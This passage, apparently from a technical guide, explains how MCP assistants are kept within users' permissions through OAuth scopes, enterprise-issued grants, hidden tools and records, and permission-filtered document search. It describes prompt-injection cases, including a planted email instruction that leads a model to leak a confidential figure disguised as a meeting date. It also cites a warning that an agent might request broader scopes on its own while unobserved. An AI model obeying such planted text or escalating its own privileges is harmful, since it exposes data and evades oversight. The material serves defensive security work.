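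After that second rejection, the client can't tell from the status code alone whether the token lacks a scope or Dana lacks permission, because MCP uses 403 for both. If the server attaches `insufficient_scope` in both cases, the client will ask Dana to consent again, even though her consent can't give her the missing permission. The server can avoid this by checking her role before it asks for more scope. It can then return an error saying that the action requires an administrator, and the assistant can suggest that she ask Omar.

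A user who has every necessary right may still need to sign in again rather than approve more scopes. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), a September article from another seller of sign-in software, describes a hypothetical agent that is about to delete a production database three hours after its user approved an administrator scope. Before the deletion, the server requires a fresh sign-in to prove that the user is still there. OAuth has a standard way to ask for one, RFC 9470, but MCP's authorization specification doesn't include it. WorkOS warns that an agent that responds to such a refusal by requesting broader scopes would increase its own privileges just when nobody may be watching. It recommends that developers build their own approval step, tied to the user, the exact operation and a recent sign-in.

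Some clients have handled even the standard case poorly. In February 2026, gurudatta-stripe reported that Cursor offered no way to approve more scopes during a session, so users had to log out completely and consent again. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, described a discrepancy between the MCP specification and OpenAI's developer instructions on how a server should request more scope. A server that follows the specification may therefore still leave some users with an error they can't resolve.

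### The client that kept losing its scopes

Before the July 2026 version, a fault in one of MCP's official software kits could cause endless consent requests, even when the user had all the necessary permissions. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes how Soormally found the fault while building an MCP server at WunderGraph, a company that makes software for connecting APIs. One of the server's tools listed employees and needed `employees:read`, and another updated an employee's mood and needed `employees:write`.

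The test used the example client from MCP's TypeScript kit. It connected with `employees:read` and listed the employees without trouble. When it tried to update a mood, the browser opened for consent, and then kept opening again. The token changed as follows:

| Scope in the token | What the client needs next | Server's answer |
|---|---|---|
| `employees:read` | `employees:write` | Refused, and the client requests `employees:write` |
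| `employees:write` | `employees:read` | Refused, and the client requests `employees:read` |
| `employees:read` | `employees:write` | Refused, and the cycle repeats |

Each time, the client replaced its list of scopes with the newly named one, when it should have added the new scope to the list. If it had, the second token would have contained both scopes and the cycle would have ended.

The kit's programmers weren't clearly at fault, because the specification then contained conflicting advice. One part recommended that servers, when naming new scopes, include those the client already had, which would let a client safely replace its list. The security advice was for servers to name exactly the scopes the operation needed. RFC 6750, the OAuth standard for presenting tokens, also describes the list as the scope needed for the requested resource. A server that followed the security advice could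 therefore set off the loop in a client written for the other recommendation.

Soormally argued that the client should keep track of earlier scopes. A server can determine what each operation requires, but to include earlier scopes it would have to inspect each client's token and add scopes unrelated to the current request. As a temporary remedy, WunderGraph added a setting that makes its server return both earlier and newly required scopes for clients that don't combine them. The July 2026 specification makes clients responsible for combining scopes, a clarification that WorkOS lists among that version's changes. If a client still replaced its earlier scopes, the limit on retries would eventually make it stop.

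### The organisation's limit through its sign-in service

So far Dana has approved each connection herself, which is awkward for a company with hundreds of employees and dozens of services. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, an optional MCP extension, moves this approval to the company's *identity provider*, the system employees use to sign in to their work applications. Carleton (2026) announced on June 18 that the extension was stable.

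The identity provider's approval takes the form of a short-lived signed document called an *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, or ID-JAG. (A JWT is a common format for signed statements.) The grant is a kind of voucher that the client exchanges for an access token. Combining the account in Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* with the May draft by Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, the process is:

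1. Dana signs in to the assistant through the firm's identity provider. The client receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. The client sends this statement back to the identity provider through OAuth token exchange. It names the service it wants to reach and, usually, the scopes it wants there.
3. The identity provider applies the administrators' policy, which may depend on Dana's groups, her role or the conditions of her sign-in. It can refuse, or approve only some of the scopes.
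4. If it approves, it signs an ID-JAG that identifies Dana, the client and the service's authorization server, and lists any scopes it approved. In the draft's example the grant lasts five minutes.
5. The client presents the grant to the service's authorization server, which validates it, applies its own policy and issues an access token.
6. The client uses that token to call the MCP server, as it would after an ordinary sign-in.

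Dana never sees a consent screen for the service. This saves her time, but that screen is where PropelAuth greys out scopes and lets users untick them. Without it, only the firm's policy and the service's authorization server can limit her scopes. If the firm grants broad scopes to every analyst, Dana cannot choose fewer.

In step 5, the authorization server must check that the identity provider's signature is valid and that the grant has not expired. The grant must name this authorization server as its recipient, so that nobody can reuse a grant meant for another service, and it must name the client that presents it. Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth for connectors* tells services to keep a separate list of trusted identity providers for each customer and to reject a grant from any other provider, even if its signature is valid. Without separate lists, one customer's identity provider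 could vouch for a user in another customer's account.

The service then has to find the account that the grant refers to. This can be hard because the identity provider may identify Dana by an internal number while the service uses her email address. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, requires a verified identity claim in the grant so that it can match the person reliably. It issues its own tokens and doesn't let its products accept the identity provider's grant directly, so Atlassian makes the final choice of scopes and decides whether the user is valid for the resource.

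In December 2025, Judith Kahrer, who was implementing an earlier version of the draft, asked on the OAuth working group's mailing list whether the service should issue every scope in the grant. Aaron Parecki, one of the draft's editors, replied that the service should respect those scopes where appropriate but not trust them blindly. In Parecki's example, a chat service lets any client read and write in channels the user already belongs to, but lets a client join new channels only if the user has consented on screen. If the identity provider's grant includes `channels:join`, the chat service leaves that scope out of the token.

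Kahrer agreed that the service should make the final decision but wanted a firmer rule, under which the token's scopes would be the intersection of those in the grant and those in the client's request. Kahrer also wanted every grant to list its scopes. Otherwise the service has to use defaults, which might differ from what the identity provider intended. The May 2026 draft still makes the list optional, although it requires the identity provider to include any scopes it has granted. The draft also lets the service grant fewer scopes than the list contains.

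Suppose the firm's policy lets analysts' assistants read and edit in both Sales and Support. The identity provider has Dana listed as an analyst, so it signs a grant for all four scopes. But Support's own permission settings give her read access only. If the service issues the token without looking up her role, it will include `support:edit`, and only a check when the assistant makes the call can stop the edit. The identity provider is even less likely to have a record of which deals Dana may open. It can keep her assistant out of a service or limit the kinds of action it may take there, but the service still has to apply Dana's own rights to each record.

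The Model Context Protocol interest group on the extension's adoption also notes that it is useful only when the identity provider, the client and the service's authorization server work together. At launch, the Model Context Protocol project named Okta as the first supported identity provider, Claude and Visual Studio Code as clients, and Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase as services. Anthropic describes its implementation as a beta and Atlassian calls its own a private beta, so although the specification is stable, a firm may not yet be able to switch the extension on for every service it uses. Where it can't, employees still approve each connection themselves.

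## How are tools, apps and records hidden from the assistant?

An integration layer can refuse an assistant's requests, and it can also hide the existence of tools, apps and records. Dana's assistant might never receive the name of a deletion tool, see Payroll in a list of apps, or find a certain confidential deal in Sales. In each case, the service needs code to filter the list and separate code to check the request. Many known failures occur because a service filters the list but doesn't check the request.

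### Tools

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets an MCP server list only the tools that the scopes of the request's token permit. Servers don't have to do this, and GitHub's MCP server does it for only one kind of token.

A GitHub user can connect by signing in through OAuth or by pasting in a *personal access token*, a credential created in GitHub's settings. "Classic" personal tokens have scopes, while "fine-grained" ones have permissions for particular repositories. GitHub (2026) describes a different treatment for each:

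| How the user connects | Tools the assistant sees | What happens if a permission is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Classic personal token | Those its scopes cover | The tool stays hidden |
| OAuth, on GitHub's hosted server | All | The user gets a prompt to approve the scope |
| Fine-grained personal token | All | GitHub's programming interface refuses the call |

For a classic token, the server sends GitHub a request at startup and reads the token's scopes from the reply. In an example from GitHub's *PAT Scope Filtering*, a user whose token has only the `repo` and `gist` scopes doesn't see tools that need `admin:org`, `project` or `notifications`. Tools that only read repositories always stay visible, because anyone may read a public repository. The server can't filter tools this way for fine-grained tokens, because GitHub's reply doesn't list their scopes.

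If the server can't read a classic token's scopes, for example because of a network fault, it logs a warning and shows every tool. GitHub's API still enforces permissions when this happens. Showing every tool would be a bad way for a security control to fail, but GitHub presents the filter as a way to reduce clutter and avoid calls that are bound to fail.

Long tool lists are a problem for language models because many clients send the whole list to the model at every turn. According to Kindo's *MCP API scoping*, which documents a gateway to many services, a user with broad shared connections can have more than 1,000 tools. A list that long exceeds the amount of text most chat clients can handle at once.

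Okta, the identity provider from the previous section, filters tools in a similar way. Okta's *Scope-based tool loading* explains that its server reads the scopes in the token after sign-in and "silently" removes tools whose required scope is missing. Okta also documents a second scope check each time a tool runs. It lists both `okta.users.read` and `okta.users.manage` for a single user-management tool. If the read scope alone makes that tool visible, only the second check can stop an assistant with just that scope from changing users.

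A filtered list controls only which tools the model is shown. Anyone who knows a hidden tool's name can still write a call to it. The name may be in public documentation or in a list the client fetched earlier. An attacker could also put it in a support ticket that the assistant reads.

`mcp-server-kubernetes`, a server for managing clusters of machines, had settings that were supposed to restrict an assistant to read-only or non-destructive tools. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the server applied these settings when it listed tools but not when it ran them, so the control was "effectively cosmetic". OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), from another such database, rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Version 3.6.0 fixed it.

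Filters can also run too early. GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026) describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, could add tools from bundled MCP servers after its policy filter had finished, so a tool the operator had forbidden could remain available. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49291* reports that a read-only token could delete an assistant's memories in `mcp-memory-service`, because the MCP route required only read access for every tool, while the web interface required a write scope to store or delete memories.

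Kindo's gateway checks the organisation's current settings at every call rather than relying on the list of tools. This includes calls to tools that the client discovered before an administrator blocked them.

### Apps and accounts

Many tools take the name of an app or account as an argument, so a user may be allowed to use the same tool in a Sales app but not in a Payroll app. Noloco, a service for building business apps, has a server for people who build and administer them. According to Noloco's *MCP Integration*, when a user connects an assistant to the server, they can choose on the sign-in screen which apps the assistant may access and whether it gets read or read-and-write access to each. By default, according to Noloco's *MCP FAQ*, the assistant can access every app in which the user is a "data admin".

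The assistant can then call a tool that lists only the approved apps. Noloco also checks the user's current role in the app at each call. If Omar loses his data-admin role in Payroll, his assistant's next call to Payroll fails, even though the assistant still has the same token.

Noloco's server also has tools for changing an app's design. All approved apps share one list of tools, so these appear if any of the apps allows building, even if the others are read-only. Omar's assistant could see a tool for deleting tables because he may use it in Sales, but Noloco would have to refuse a call to use it in Support.

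This server ignores Noloco's row-level permissions, which limit a user to certain records. Noloco warns that a connected assistant can read and change every record in an approved app. That is within a data admin's authority over all the data, but someone who normally works in a filtered view may not expect the assistant to see records outside it. Noloco's separate server for ordinary app users applies their record and field permissions and has no tool that can delete records.

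Softr, another app builder, bases what the assistant can do on the app's screens. Softr's *App MCP Server* describes a design in which a list on a screen lets the assistant read the records in that list, and a form lets it create new records using only the form's fields. If no screen shows a table, the assistant can't access it. People who build apps this way don't have to maintain separate rules for assistants. But leaving data off a screen doesn't block a direct request for it, so Softr's server has to enforce the limits that the screens imply.

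Neptune Software and ActivityInfo use the roles they already assign to people. In Neptune's app-building platform, each role includes certain design tools, with "Display" or "Edit" access to each. According to Neptune Software's *Access control*, the platform checks that access at every call. For most users, it then checks whether their roles cover the *development package*, the group of apps and files being worked on. If they don't, someone with "Edit" access to the app designer can't change an app in that package.

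In ActivityInfo, which stores records in forms and folders, an administrator has to switch on assistant access for each database. The user's role then determines which folders, forms, records and fields the assistant can see, according to ActivityInfo's *Understanding permissions for AI assistants*. If the user's only permission is to edit one folder, the assistant can't see that the others exist.

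Kapoq's connector lets teams query data about brands. Delaire's *Kapoq MCP Connector* describes a page where an administrator selects the accounts each user may query. The connector hides everything else, "including the names of other accounts". Names alone can be sensitive. If an agency worked for two rival drinks companies, for example, the team serving one might not be supposed to know about the other.

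All of these descriptions come from the suppliers. They are good evidence of how the products are meant to work, but they don't show that the code works that way. A buyer could test this by connecting as a restricted user and calling a tool with the name of an app that isn't on the list.

MCPHub, software for managing many MCP servers in one place, let ordinary users see and edit only the servers they owned. But OSV's *CVE-2026-79750* records that before version 1.0.30 any signed-in user could run tools on other people's servers, including servers missing from that user's own list. Some of those servers could read files or use their owners' keys to cloud services. Corgea describes a similar gap in a gateway called Obot, whose menu hid a restricted server that a user could still reach by its identifier.

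### Records

So far, the example of Dana's firm has only covered access to whole apps. Suppose now that Sales holds deals numbered 1 to 200, and that Dana may open the 160 in her region. Deal 118, a confidential acquisition, isn't one of them. The integration layer has a `list_deals` tool and a `get_deal` tool.

1. Dana asks what deals are open. `list_deals` looks up her region and returns only deals she may see, so deal 118 is missing.
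2. She then asks the assistant to summarise a support ticket. The ticket contains the words "see also deal 118".
3. The assistant calls `get_deal` with the number 118, because the deal seems relevant.
4. The server confirms that the token is valid, that it has the `sales:read` scope and that analysts may read Sales. It doesn't check whether Dana may open this particular deal, so it returns the whole record.

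The list worked correctly, and there was no attack. The server would have refused the request if the last step had included a check of the user's permission for that specific object. OWASP calls this kind of flaw broken object-level authorization.

OWASP's *API1:2023 Broken Object Level Authorization* (2023) explains that the flaw is so common because servers usually don't fully track what a client has seen, so they rely on the identifiers the client sends to decide which object to fetch. OWASP advises a permission check wherever a program receives an object's identifier and acts on that object. GCVE, a vulnerability database, links 5,491 recorded flaws to the general weakness of letting users reach other people's data by changing an identifier.

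OWASP rates the flaw as easy to detect, and it is for a person with two test accounts, who can log in to one and try to open a record that belongs to the other. Automated tools do less well because, as Auth0 points out, they can analyse the structure of the code but lack the context to understand what the business intended. For example, nothing in the code for `get_deal` shows that Dana should not be able to see deal 118.

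Developers sometimes replace record numbers like 118 with long random identifiers, which nobody can find by counting upwards. Auth0 notes that this reduces the risk but doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker who gets the identifier another way can still access the record. This defence is weaker with assistants because they read tickets, emails and logs where people paste links containing these identifiers.

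The MCP specification has a similar warning about *handles*, the identifiers a server gives out so that later calls can refer to the same thing. In its example, one tool creates a shopping basket called `bsk_a1b2c3` and another adds an item to it. The specification calls a handle "a name, not a capability" and tells servers to check the caller's authorization each time. This is the reverse of Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, in which a reference to a file also carried the right to use it. But if a server has no sign-in, anyone who has the handle can use it, so the specification recommends making it hard to guess and limiting its lifetime.

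The July 2026 version of MCP also removed a call that listed a user's running tasks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, a server without sessions couldn't safely limit that list to the right requester.

Copies of a record need the same protection as the original. CodeAnt AI's *CVE-2026-54052* describes a flaw in n8n-MCP, a server for an automation product. When several customers shared one server, a signed-in customer could read or manage another's saved workflow backups.

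One way to keep a list and a lookup consistent is to base both on the same rule. In *Designing safer listItems and getItem permissions*, Sallai gives the example of a ticketing system with one address for listing a project's tickets and another for fetching a ticket by its identifier. Both need an authorization check, but in some systems a single permission to list can also cover fetching. Some databases can also apply a rule to every row, whichever tool sends the query.

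### From one record to a whole list

Listing every deal Dana may open can take a computer far more work than checking whether she may open deal 118. The difference is clearest in *relationship-based access control*, which derives rights from stored relations among users, groups and objects. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the design of a system of this kind, also called Zanzibar, that Google built for services including Calendar, Drive and YouTube. Ibrahim and Li's framework, discussed earlier, adds agents to a graph of such relations.

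In Zanzibar's notation, a relation has the form object#relation@user. Sales might store these three:

| Stored relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `deal:118#viewer@omar` | Omar may view deal 118 |
| `deal:121#viewer@group:north#member` | Members of the North group may view deal 121 |
| `group:north#member@dana` | Dana is a member of the North group |

If X stands for an object and a relation, such as `deal:121#viewer`, the basic check for a user U is:

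CHECK(U, X) is true if X@U is stored, or if X@Y is stored for some set of users Y and CHECK(U, Y) is true.

For deal 121, the system finds no relation that names Dana directly. It finds that members of North are viewers and that Dana is a member of North, so she can view the deal. For deal 118, it finds only Omar, so she cannot view it. A service can add general rules, for example that every editor is also a viewer or that a document inherits the viewers of its folder.

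These checks are fast even at Google's size. Pang and colleagues report that its system stores more than two trillion relations. Over a sample week, the median time for an ordinary check never rose much above 3 milliseconds. A check starts from a known object and can stop as soon as it finds one valid path to the user.

A program that lists everything Dana may open has no single object to start from and can't stop at the first success. It could check every object, but checking a million documents one after another at 3 milliseconds each would take 50 minutes. It could instead start from Dana and work outwards through her groups, the groups that contain those, the folders they may view and the documents inside, but it would have to follow every branch. OpenFGA is an open-source system of the same type, and its *Search With Permissions* warns that rules containing "and" or exceptions ("but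 not") take more computation to evaluate than rules containing only "or".

Zanzibar has no direct call for listing the objects a user may access. It lets other services build their own indexes by reporting who may access an object and sending out changes as they happen. Later systems do offer a listing call. AuthZed's *Querying Data*, the documentation for the permissions database SpiceDB, describes SpiceDB's call as "a heavy request" that can cause problems with more than 10,000 results.

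Developers who need a filtered list have three main options, which OpenFGA and AuthZed's *Protecting a List Endpoint* both describe:

- **List, then search.** The program fetches the identifiers of everything Dana may open and searches only among those. This is simple and works well when she has access to few objects.
- **Search, then check.** The program finds matching deals first, checks them in batches and discards those Dana may not open. If she may open one match in 50, it has to examine about 1,000 matches to fill a page of 20.
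- **Keep a local index.** The program stores its own copy of who may open what and updates it as permissions change. Searches are fast, but there is more to maintain. In the index that Zanzibar uses for nested groups, one changed relation can lead to tens of thousands of updates.

OpenFGA recommends a local index for something like Google Drive, where a user may open many documents but only a small share of the total. For a service like Twitter, where most posts are public, it suggests searching first and then removing the few results the user may not see. Because an index can lag behind a change in permissions, OpenFGA also suggests checking each result before showing it. The same choice applies to assistants that search a company's documents.

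A list may also leave out things the user is allowed to open. OpenFGA's ordinary listing call has a fixed cap on results, and its streaming version stops at a time limit. In SpiceDB, according to Sonatype's *CVE-2025-65111*, a bug made the listing call miss objects under certain rules, while other calls still gave correct answers. These omissions don't expose any data, but an assistant that treats the list as complete could tell Dana that a deal she is allowed to open doesn't exist.

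### Leaks of existence

A service can protect the contents of a record and still reveal that the record exists. Suppose `get_deal` now has its object-level check and returns "forbidden" for deal 118 but "not found" for deal 999. An assistant could try every number and work out which deals Dana isn't supposed to see, and roughly how many there are. If the service returns "not found" in both cases, it reveals much less.

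AuthZed suggests that a service with detailed permissions return an empty list both when there is no data and when there is none the user is authorized to see. For a service with only broad permissions, it considers a "forbidden" response reasonable.

Kindo's gateway uses both approaches. A call to a tool that the organisation has blocked returns the invalid-parameters error, the same code as in MCP's example of a tool that doesn't exist. If the organisation requires a person to approve the tool first, the gateway returns `manual_approval_required`. This reveals that the tool exists, but the user also learns what to do next.

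Counts and totals can reveal details of a hidden record as well as its existence. Suppose Sales reports that a customer has four deals worth €900,000 in all, and Dana can open only three of them, worth €650,000. The deal she can't open must be worth €250,000. An assistant could do this subtraction and report the result if she asked why the figures didn't add up.

The service could instead calculate the total from Dana's three deals, but then she might mistake €650,000 for the full amount. ActivityInfo warns its users that a database administrator who asks for a figure gets one that covers every record, while a colleague whose role covers two provinces gets a figure for those two, "with nothing to indicate that the rest exists". A fixed label such as "includes only records you can open" would help. If every user saw it, including those with full access, it wouldn't reveal whether anything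 was missing.

Autocomplete, error messages and tool descriptions need the same filter. GitHub (2025) added autocomplete for repository owners, repository names and file paths to its MCP server. No leak from it is known, but any autocomplete that drew suggestions from an unfiltered list would disclose the name of a secret project. An error such as "a deal called Project Heron already exists" also discloses a secret name, and a tool description that lists every app the firm uses discloses the apps that should be hidden.

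Error messages are especially awkward because MCP encourages servers to write errors that help the model correct its mistake, and encourages clients to pass those errors on to the model. A message saying that deal 118 belongs to the acquisitions team, and that Dana should ask them for access, would be helpful, but it would also reveal the acquisition to her.

### What hiding costs

If a service hides everything a user lacks permission for, neither the user nor the assistant can tell whether something doesn't exist or the user just isn't allowed to see it. Suppose Dana should have access to a deal, but an administrator put her in the wrong group. The assistant reports that there is no such deal. Dana may then create a duplicate, or spend an hour looking for the record because she thinks somebody deleted it. If the service had returned a "forbidden" error, she would have known to ask Omar.

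Hidden tools have the same drawback. GitHub's troubleshooting advice for classic tokens covers users who can't find a tool because their token lacks the required scope. The assistant can't explain this because the tool is hidden from it. Hiding a tool also prevents the step-up described in the previous section, because the assistant never makes the call that would start it. This is why GitHub's hosted server shows every tool to people who sign in through OAuth. They can approve a scope when they first need it, whereas a classic token's scopes don't change during a session.

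How much to hide should depend on whether the existence of an app or record is itself a secret. Everyone at Dana's firm knows that it has a Payroll app, so the assistant can safely tell her that she needs an administrator's permission to use it. But the existence of a confidential deal or another client's account may be secret. For those, the service can return the same message whether the record is missing or Dana lacks access, such as "this record doesn't exist or you don't have access to it". Dana then knows that access might be the problem and can ask for it, but the message doesn't reveal whether the record exists.

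## How does document search keep to the user's permissions?

Suppose Dana asks her assistant how the firm handles late refunds. The answer could be in any of the firm's thousands of documents, which is more text than a language model can read for every question. Most assistants get round this with *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search program finds a few relevant passages and the model writes its answer from them. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, describes the usual steps:

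1. In advance, an indexing program splits every document into short passages, or *chunks*. It turns each chunk into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning, and stores the embeddings in an index.
2. When Dana asks a question, the search program turns it into an embedding too and finds the chunks with the nearest embeddings, perhaps the top ten.
3. The program gives those chunks to the model along with the question, and the model writes the answer.

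The index needs its own permission filter because the search works on copies. The search ranks chunks by how closely they match the question, regardless of who may read them. If Dana asks what managers earn, the best match may be a salary table in Payroll. She isn't allowed to open that table in Payroll, but the search takes the chunk from the index, so Payroll's permission check never runs.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, tested document search on an index shared by three invented departments (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents. They had users from one department search for another's documents. Without a permission filter, 98–100% of these searches returned at least one chunk the user had no right to see. With the filter, none did. The filter also worked against 90 queries with injected instructions, such as claims to have a different role, because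 it runs outside the model and doesn't depend on the wording of the question. Because these users were deliberately looking for forbidden documents, the test doesn't show how often ordinary questions would return them.

### Filtering before the search, after it, or at the source

An *early filter* stores a copy of each document's permissions with its chunks and searches only the chunks the user may read. A *late filter*, the "search, then check" option from the previous section, passes the model only the search results the user may read, as OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* recommends. With *live search*, the assistant uses the user's own access to query the service that holds the documents, and the service applies its usual checks.

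| | Speed | Recall (share of the relevant, permitted chunks found) | Freshness of permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early filter | Fast, if the index supports filters | High | As old as the last copy |
| Late filter | Slow when the user may see little, because the search must fetch many extra hits | Poor when most of the best matches are hidden | Current, if each check uses the source's live permissions |
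| Live search | Depends on each service's response time | Depends on each service's search | Current |

A late filter is the easiest to add to an existing search, but it works badly for people with narrow access. Suppose Dana is allowed to see 5% of the firm's chunks, scattered at random, and the search fetches ten hits. The chance that she is allowed to see none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the assistant would find nothing for most questions, even if the index held useful chunks that she could read.

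The search can make up for this by fetching more hits. To expect ten that Dana may see, it has to fetch 10 / 0.05 = 200. In general, if the index holds N chunks and the user may see V of them, the search has to fetch N / V times as many hits (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026, *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*). For Dana, that factor is 20.

Fetching 200 hits would give Dana ten visible chunks on average, but she would still get fewer than ten about 45% of the time. The search would have to fetch about 310 hits to give her at least ten in 95% of cases. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) states that a search that fetches α times as many hits as it needs will fall short exactly when more than 1 − 1/α of them are hidden. Fetching 200 hits to get ten makes α = 20, so the threshold is 95%, which is also the average share of hits hidden from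 Dana.

Real permissions tend to follow subject matter, so the share of the best matches a user can open depends on the question. If Dana asks about her own region's deals, she may be able to read most of the best matches, and 20 hits could be plenty. If she asks about managers' pay, all 310 hits could come from Payroll. A search tuned for the average question will therefore fail when the user can't open most of the best matches.

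The problem also gets worse as the index gains more of other people's documents. In an artificial index, Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many hits as they needed and then filtered them. With 100 chunks in the index, the search found all the chunks it should have. With 1,000 it found 10%, and with 50,000 only 0.2%, though nothing leaked. To avoid this loss, they recommend databases that can filter during the search.

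Filtering documents by permission need not make users wait much longer for an answer. In Arceo and Narsing's system, the permission check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, most of it spent confirming who the user was, while the model took between three and seven seconds to write an answer.

An early filter can still be awkward to build. Many indexes link each chunk to its nearest neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the best match. If the search may use only the chunks Dana can read, it may be unable to reach the best match among them. A firm could build a separate index for each role, but would then have to store shared chunks several times. In a small example by Han and colleagues with three roles, separate indexes took 1.5 times the storage of a single one, and copying only some groups of chunks took 1.2 times. Their method chooses which groups to copy within a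 storage limit, and it ran 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE, an earlier method. They also found that a single index with a late filter is more efficient when the user may see a large share of the data, so it would suit Omar, who can read everything.

Studies disagree somewhat about how unsafe late filters are. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, surveyed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and concluded that late checks are far riskier than early ones. They cite an experiment by Namboothiri in which searching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of queries. But Arceo and Narsing's late filter exposed none. The two studies may count exposure differently, since any late filter lets forbidden chunks reach the program that does the filtering. If that program fails or skips the check, nothing else keeps those chunks from the model.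 Late filters can also leak indirectly. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes how an attacker can infer hidden values from the way a database responds to many carefully chosen searches.

In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an insurance officer may see claim 4471 but not claim 4472. The paper says a late filter is not enough by itself, so its design adds an early filter before it and puts the most sensitive documents in a separate index. Both filters should be ordinary code, as *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues. In *ARBITER* (2025), a fixed filter did better than one made of language models.

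Live search avoids copying permissions, and for some questions it is the only option. In Ahmed's example, a user asks how many open orders a customer has. No document contains the answer, so the assistant has to query a database. In a small test with 21 questions and four roles, an agent that ran its queries directly broke the access rules seven times. An agent that first checked the user's rights to the customer and the data never broke them, and it was just as accurate on the questions both answered.

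### Copied permissions that no longer match

Suppose the firm removes Dana from a Support project at 9 a.m. Support refuses her requests immediately, but if the index copies permissions from Support every hour, her assistant may keep finding the project's documents until 10 a.m.

One permission change can also require many updates. If a folder holds 2,000 documents of ten chunks each, and every chunk has its own list of permitted users, removing one person means rewriting 20,000 lists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* identifies this as the main weakness of early filters. Storing group names instead of people's names helps when somebody leaves a group, because only the membership list changes, but not when the folder's owner removes a whole group from the folder.

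Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, attribute out-of-date permissions to the common practice of keeping embeddings in a specialised database, separate from the one that holds permissions. They put both in a single PostgreSQL database, so that one update changes them together. In tests on 50,000 documents, this removed the period in which the two did not match and made searches limited to one customer's data 74% faster. A firm whose documents are stored in an outside service such as OneDrive would still have to copy permissions into that database, and the copies could be out of date.

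Copied permissions can also be wrong from the start. In a prototype described in *Context Kubernetes* (2026), sales agents received personnel policy in most queries because one field had been omitted, "while every permission check passed". The checks correctly compared the user's role with the document's label, but the label was wrong. Liu and colleagues found that claims of zero leakage in this research area often depend on perfectly clean labels. An index is safer if it hides any unlabelled chunk until someone labels it, although a document with the wrong label would still get through.

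A late check against the source's current permissions removes documents Dana has just lost access to. But it can't restore a document Omar shared with her a few minutes ago, because the early filter has already removed it.

### Summaries and deleted documents

Information from a document can also end up in places that the document's permissions don't cover. If Omar asks the assistant to summarise deal 118, the confidential acquisition, and saves the summary in a folder open to all analysts, Dana can find it. The filter works correctly when it shows her the summary, because she has access to the folder. To prevent this, the service could let people read a summary only if they may read all of its sources.

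An AI tool can reveal the facts in a protected document without copying its wording. Liu and colleagues tested a guard that deleted any run of eight words matching a protected document. It eliminated long copied passages, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting them to the earlier answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model.

Embeddings can hold recoverable content too, even after someone deletes the document. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) extracted "deleted" embeddings from the files of two common index programs. One had only marked them as deleted, and the other had no way to delete them. A model that converts embeddings back into text recovered 25.5% of the people's names and 46.4% of the places in 98 short biographies. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, which were unlike its training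 text. Dana couldn't do this through her assistant, because the attacker needs the index files, for example from a stolen backup. Encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key on deletion reduced recovery to zero.

### When several people will see the answer

So far the filter has used only the rights of the person asking. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, argue that this isn't enough when other people will read the result. They propose *participant-aware access control*, under which the assistant may use a document only if everyone involved in the exchange may read it. If U₁ to Uₙ are the sets of documents that the n participants may read, the assistant may use only:

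U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ Uₙ

In their main example, an outsider sends an ordinary-looking email with a hidden instruction to look up a confidential figure and include it in the reply. When the recipient asks the assistant to draft an answer, the search finds the figure in the recipient's own documents. The model then disguises the figure as an innocent detail, such as a proposed meeting date. The recipient notices nothing odd, approves the draft and sends the figure to the attacker.

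As with the instruction hidden in a support ticket, a permission cap doesn't stop this attack. Bhatt and colleagues argue that tools for detecting hidden instructions or suspicious replies will always miss some. An honest request and a malicious one can also be for exactly the same figure, so the deciding factor is who will receive it. Their rule keeps the document from the model because the outsider has no right to read it. If the user reviews drafts before sending them, the assistant may ask for explicit consent to include the document. An assistant that sends messages by itself must leave it out.

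The rule can remove most of the assistant's usefulness. A customer can open almost none of the firm's documents, so the assistant could use almost none of them in a reply without Omar's consent. But the right to open a file is a poor guide to which facts its owner would be happy to share. Omar may well want to quote a price from a list the customer can't open. If the assistant asks him about every such fact, he may start approving the requests without reading them.

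Even colleagues can have access to few of the same documents. If Dana and a colleague could each read 5% of the documents, and one's access had no relation to the other's, they would have only 0.25% of all documents in common, though people on the same team usually share far more. For a jointly written document, the assistant would have to check the permissions of everyone who can read it, and a person who joins later may still learn something they aren't permitted to see from text already in it.

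### Models trained on the firm's documents

A firm can also *fine-tune* a model, or train it further on the firm's own documents so that it learns the firm's terms and habits. The trained model doesn't keep the documents as separate files, so a search filter can't remove the ones a user may not read. Bhatt and colleagues therefore apply their rule to the whole model, so a person may use it only if they may read every document it was trained on. If the firm trained a model on all its Sales, Support and Payroll records, Omar could use it but Dana couldn't.

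Bhatt and colleagues considered weaker protections and rejected them. A filter on the model's output can look for salaries or account numbers, but it can't determine which training document an answer came from. *Differential privacy* adds noise during training to limit what a model reveals about any one record. In a firm, it has to protect large groups of related records, and they argue that the noise this requires would make the model too poor to use.

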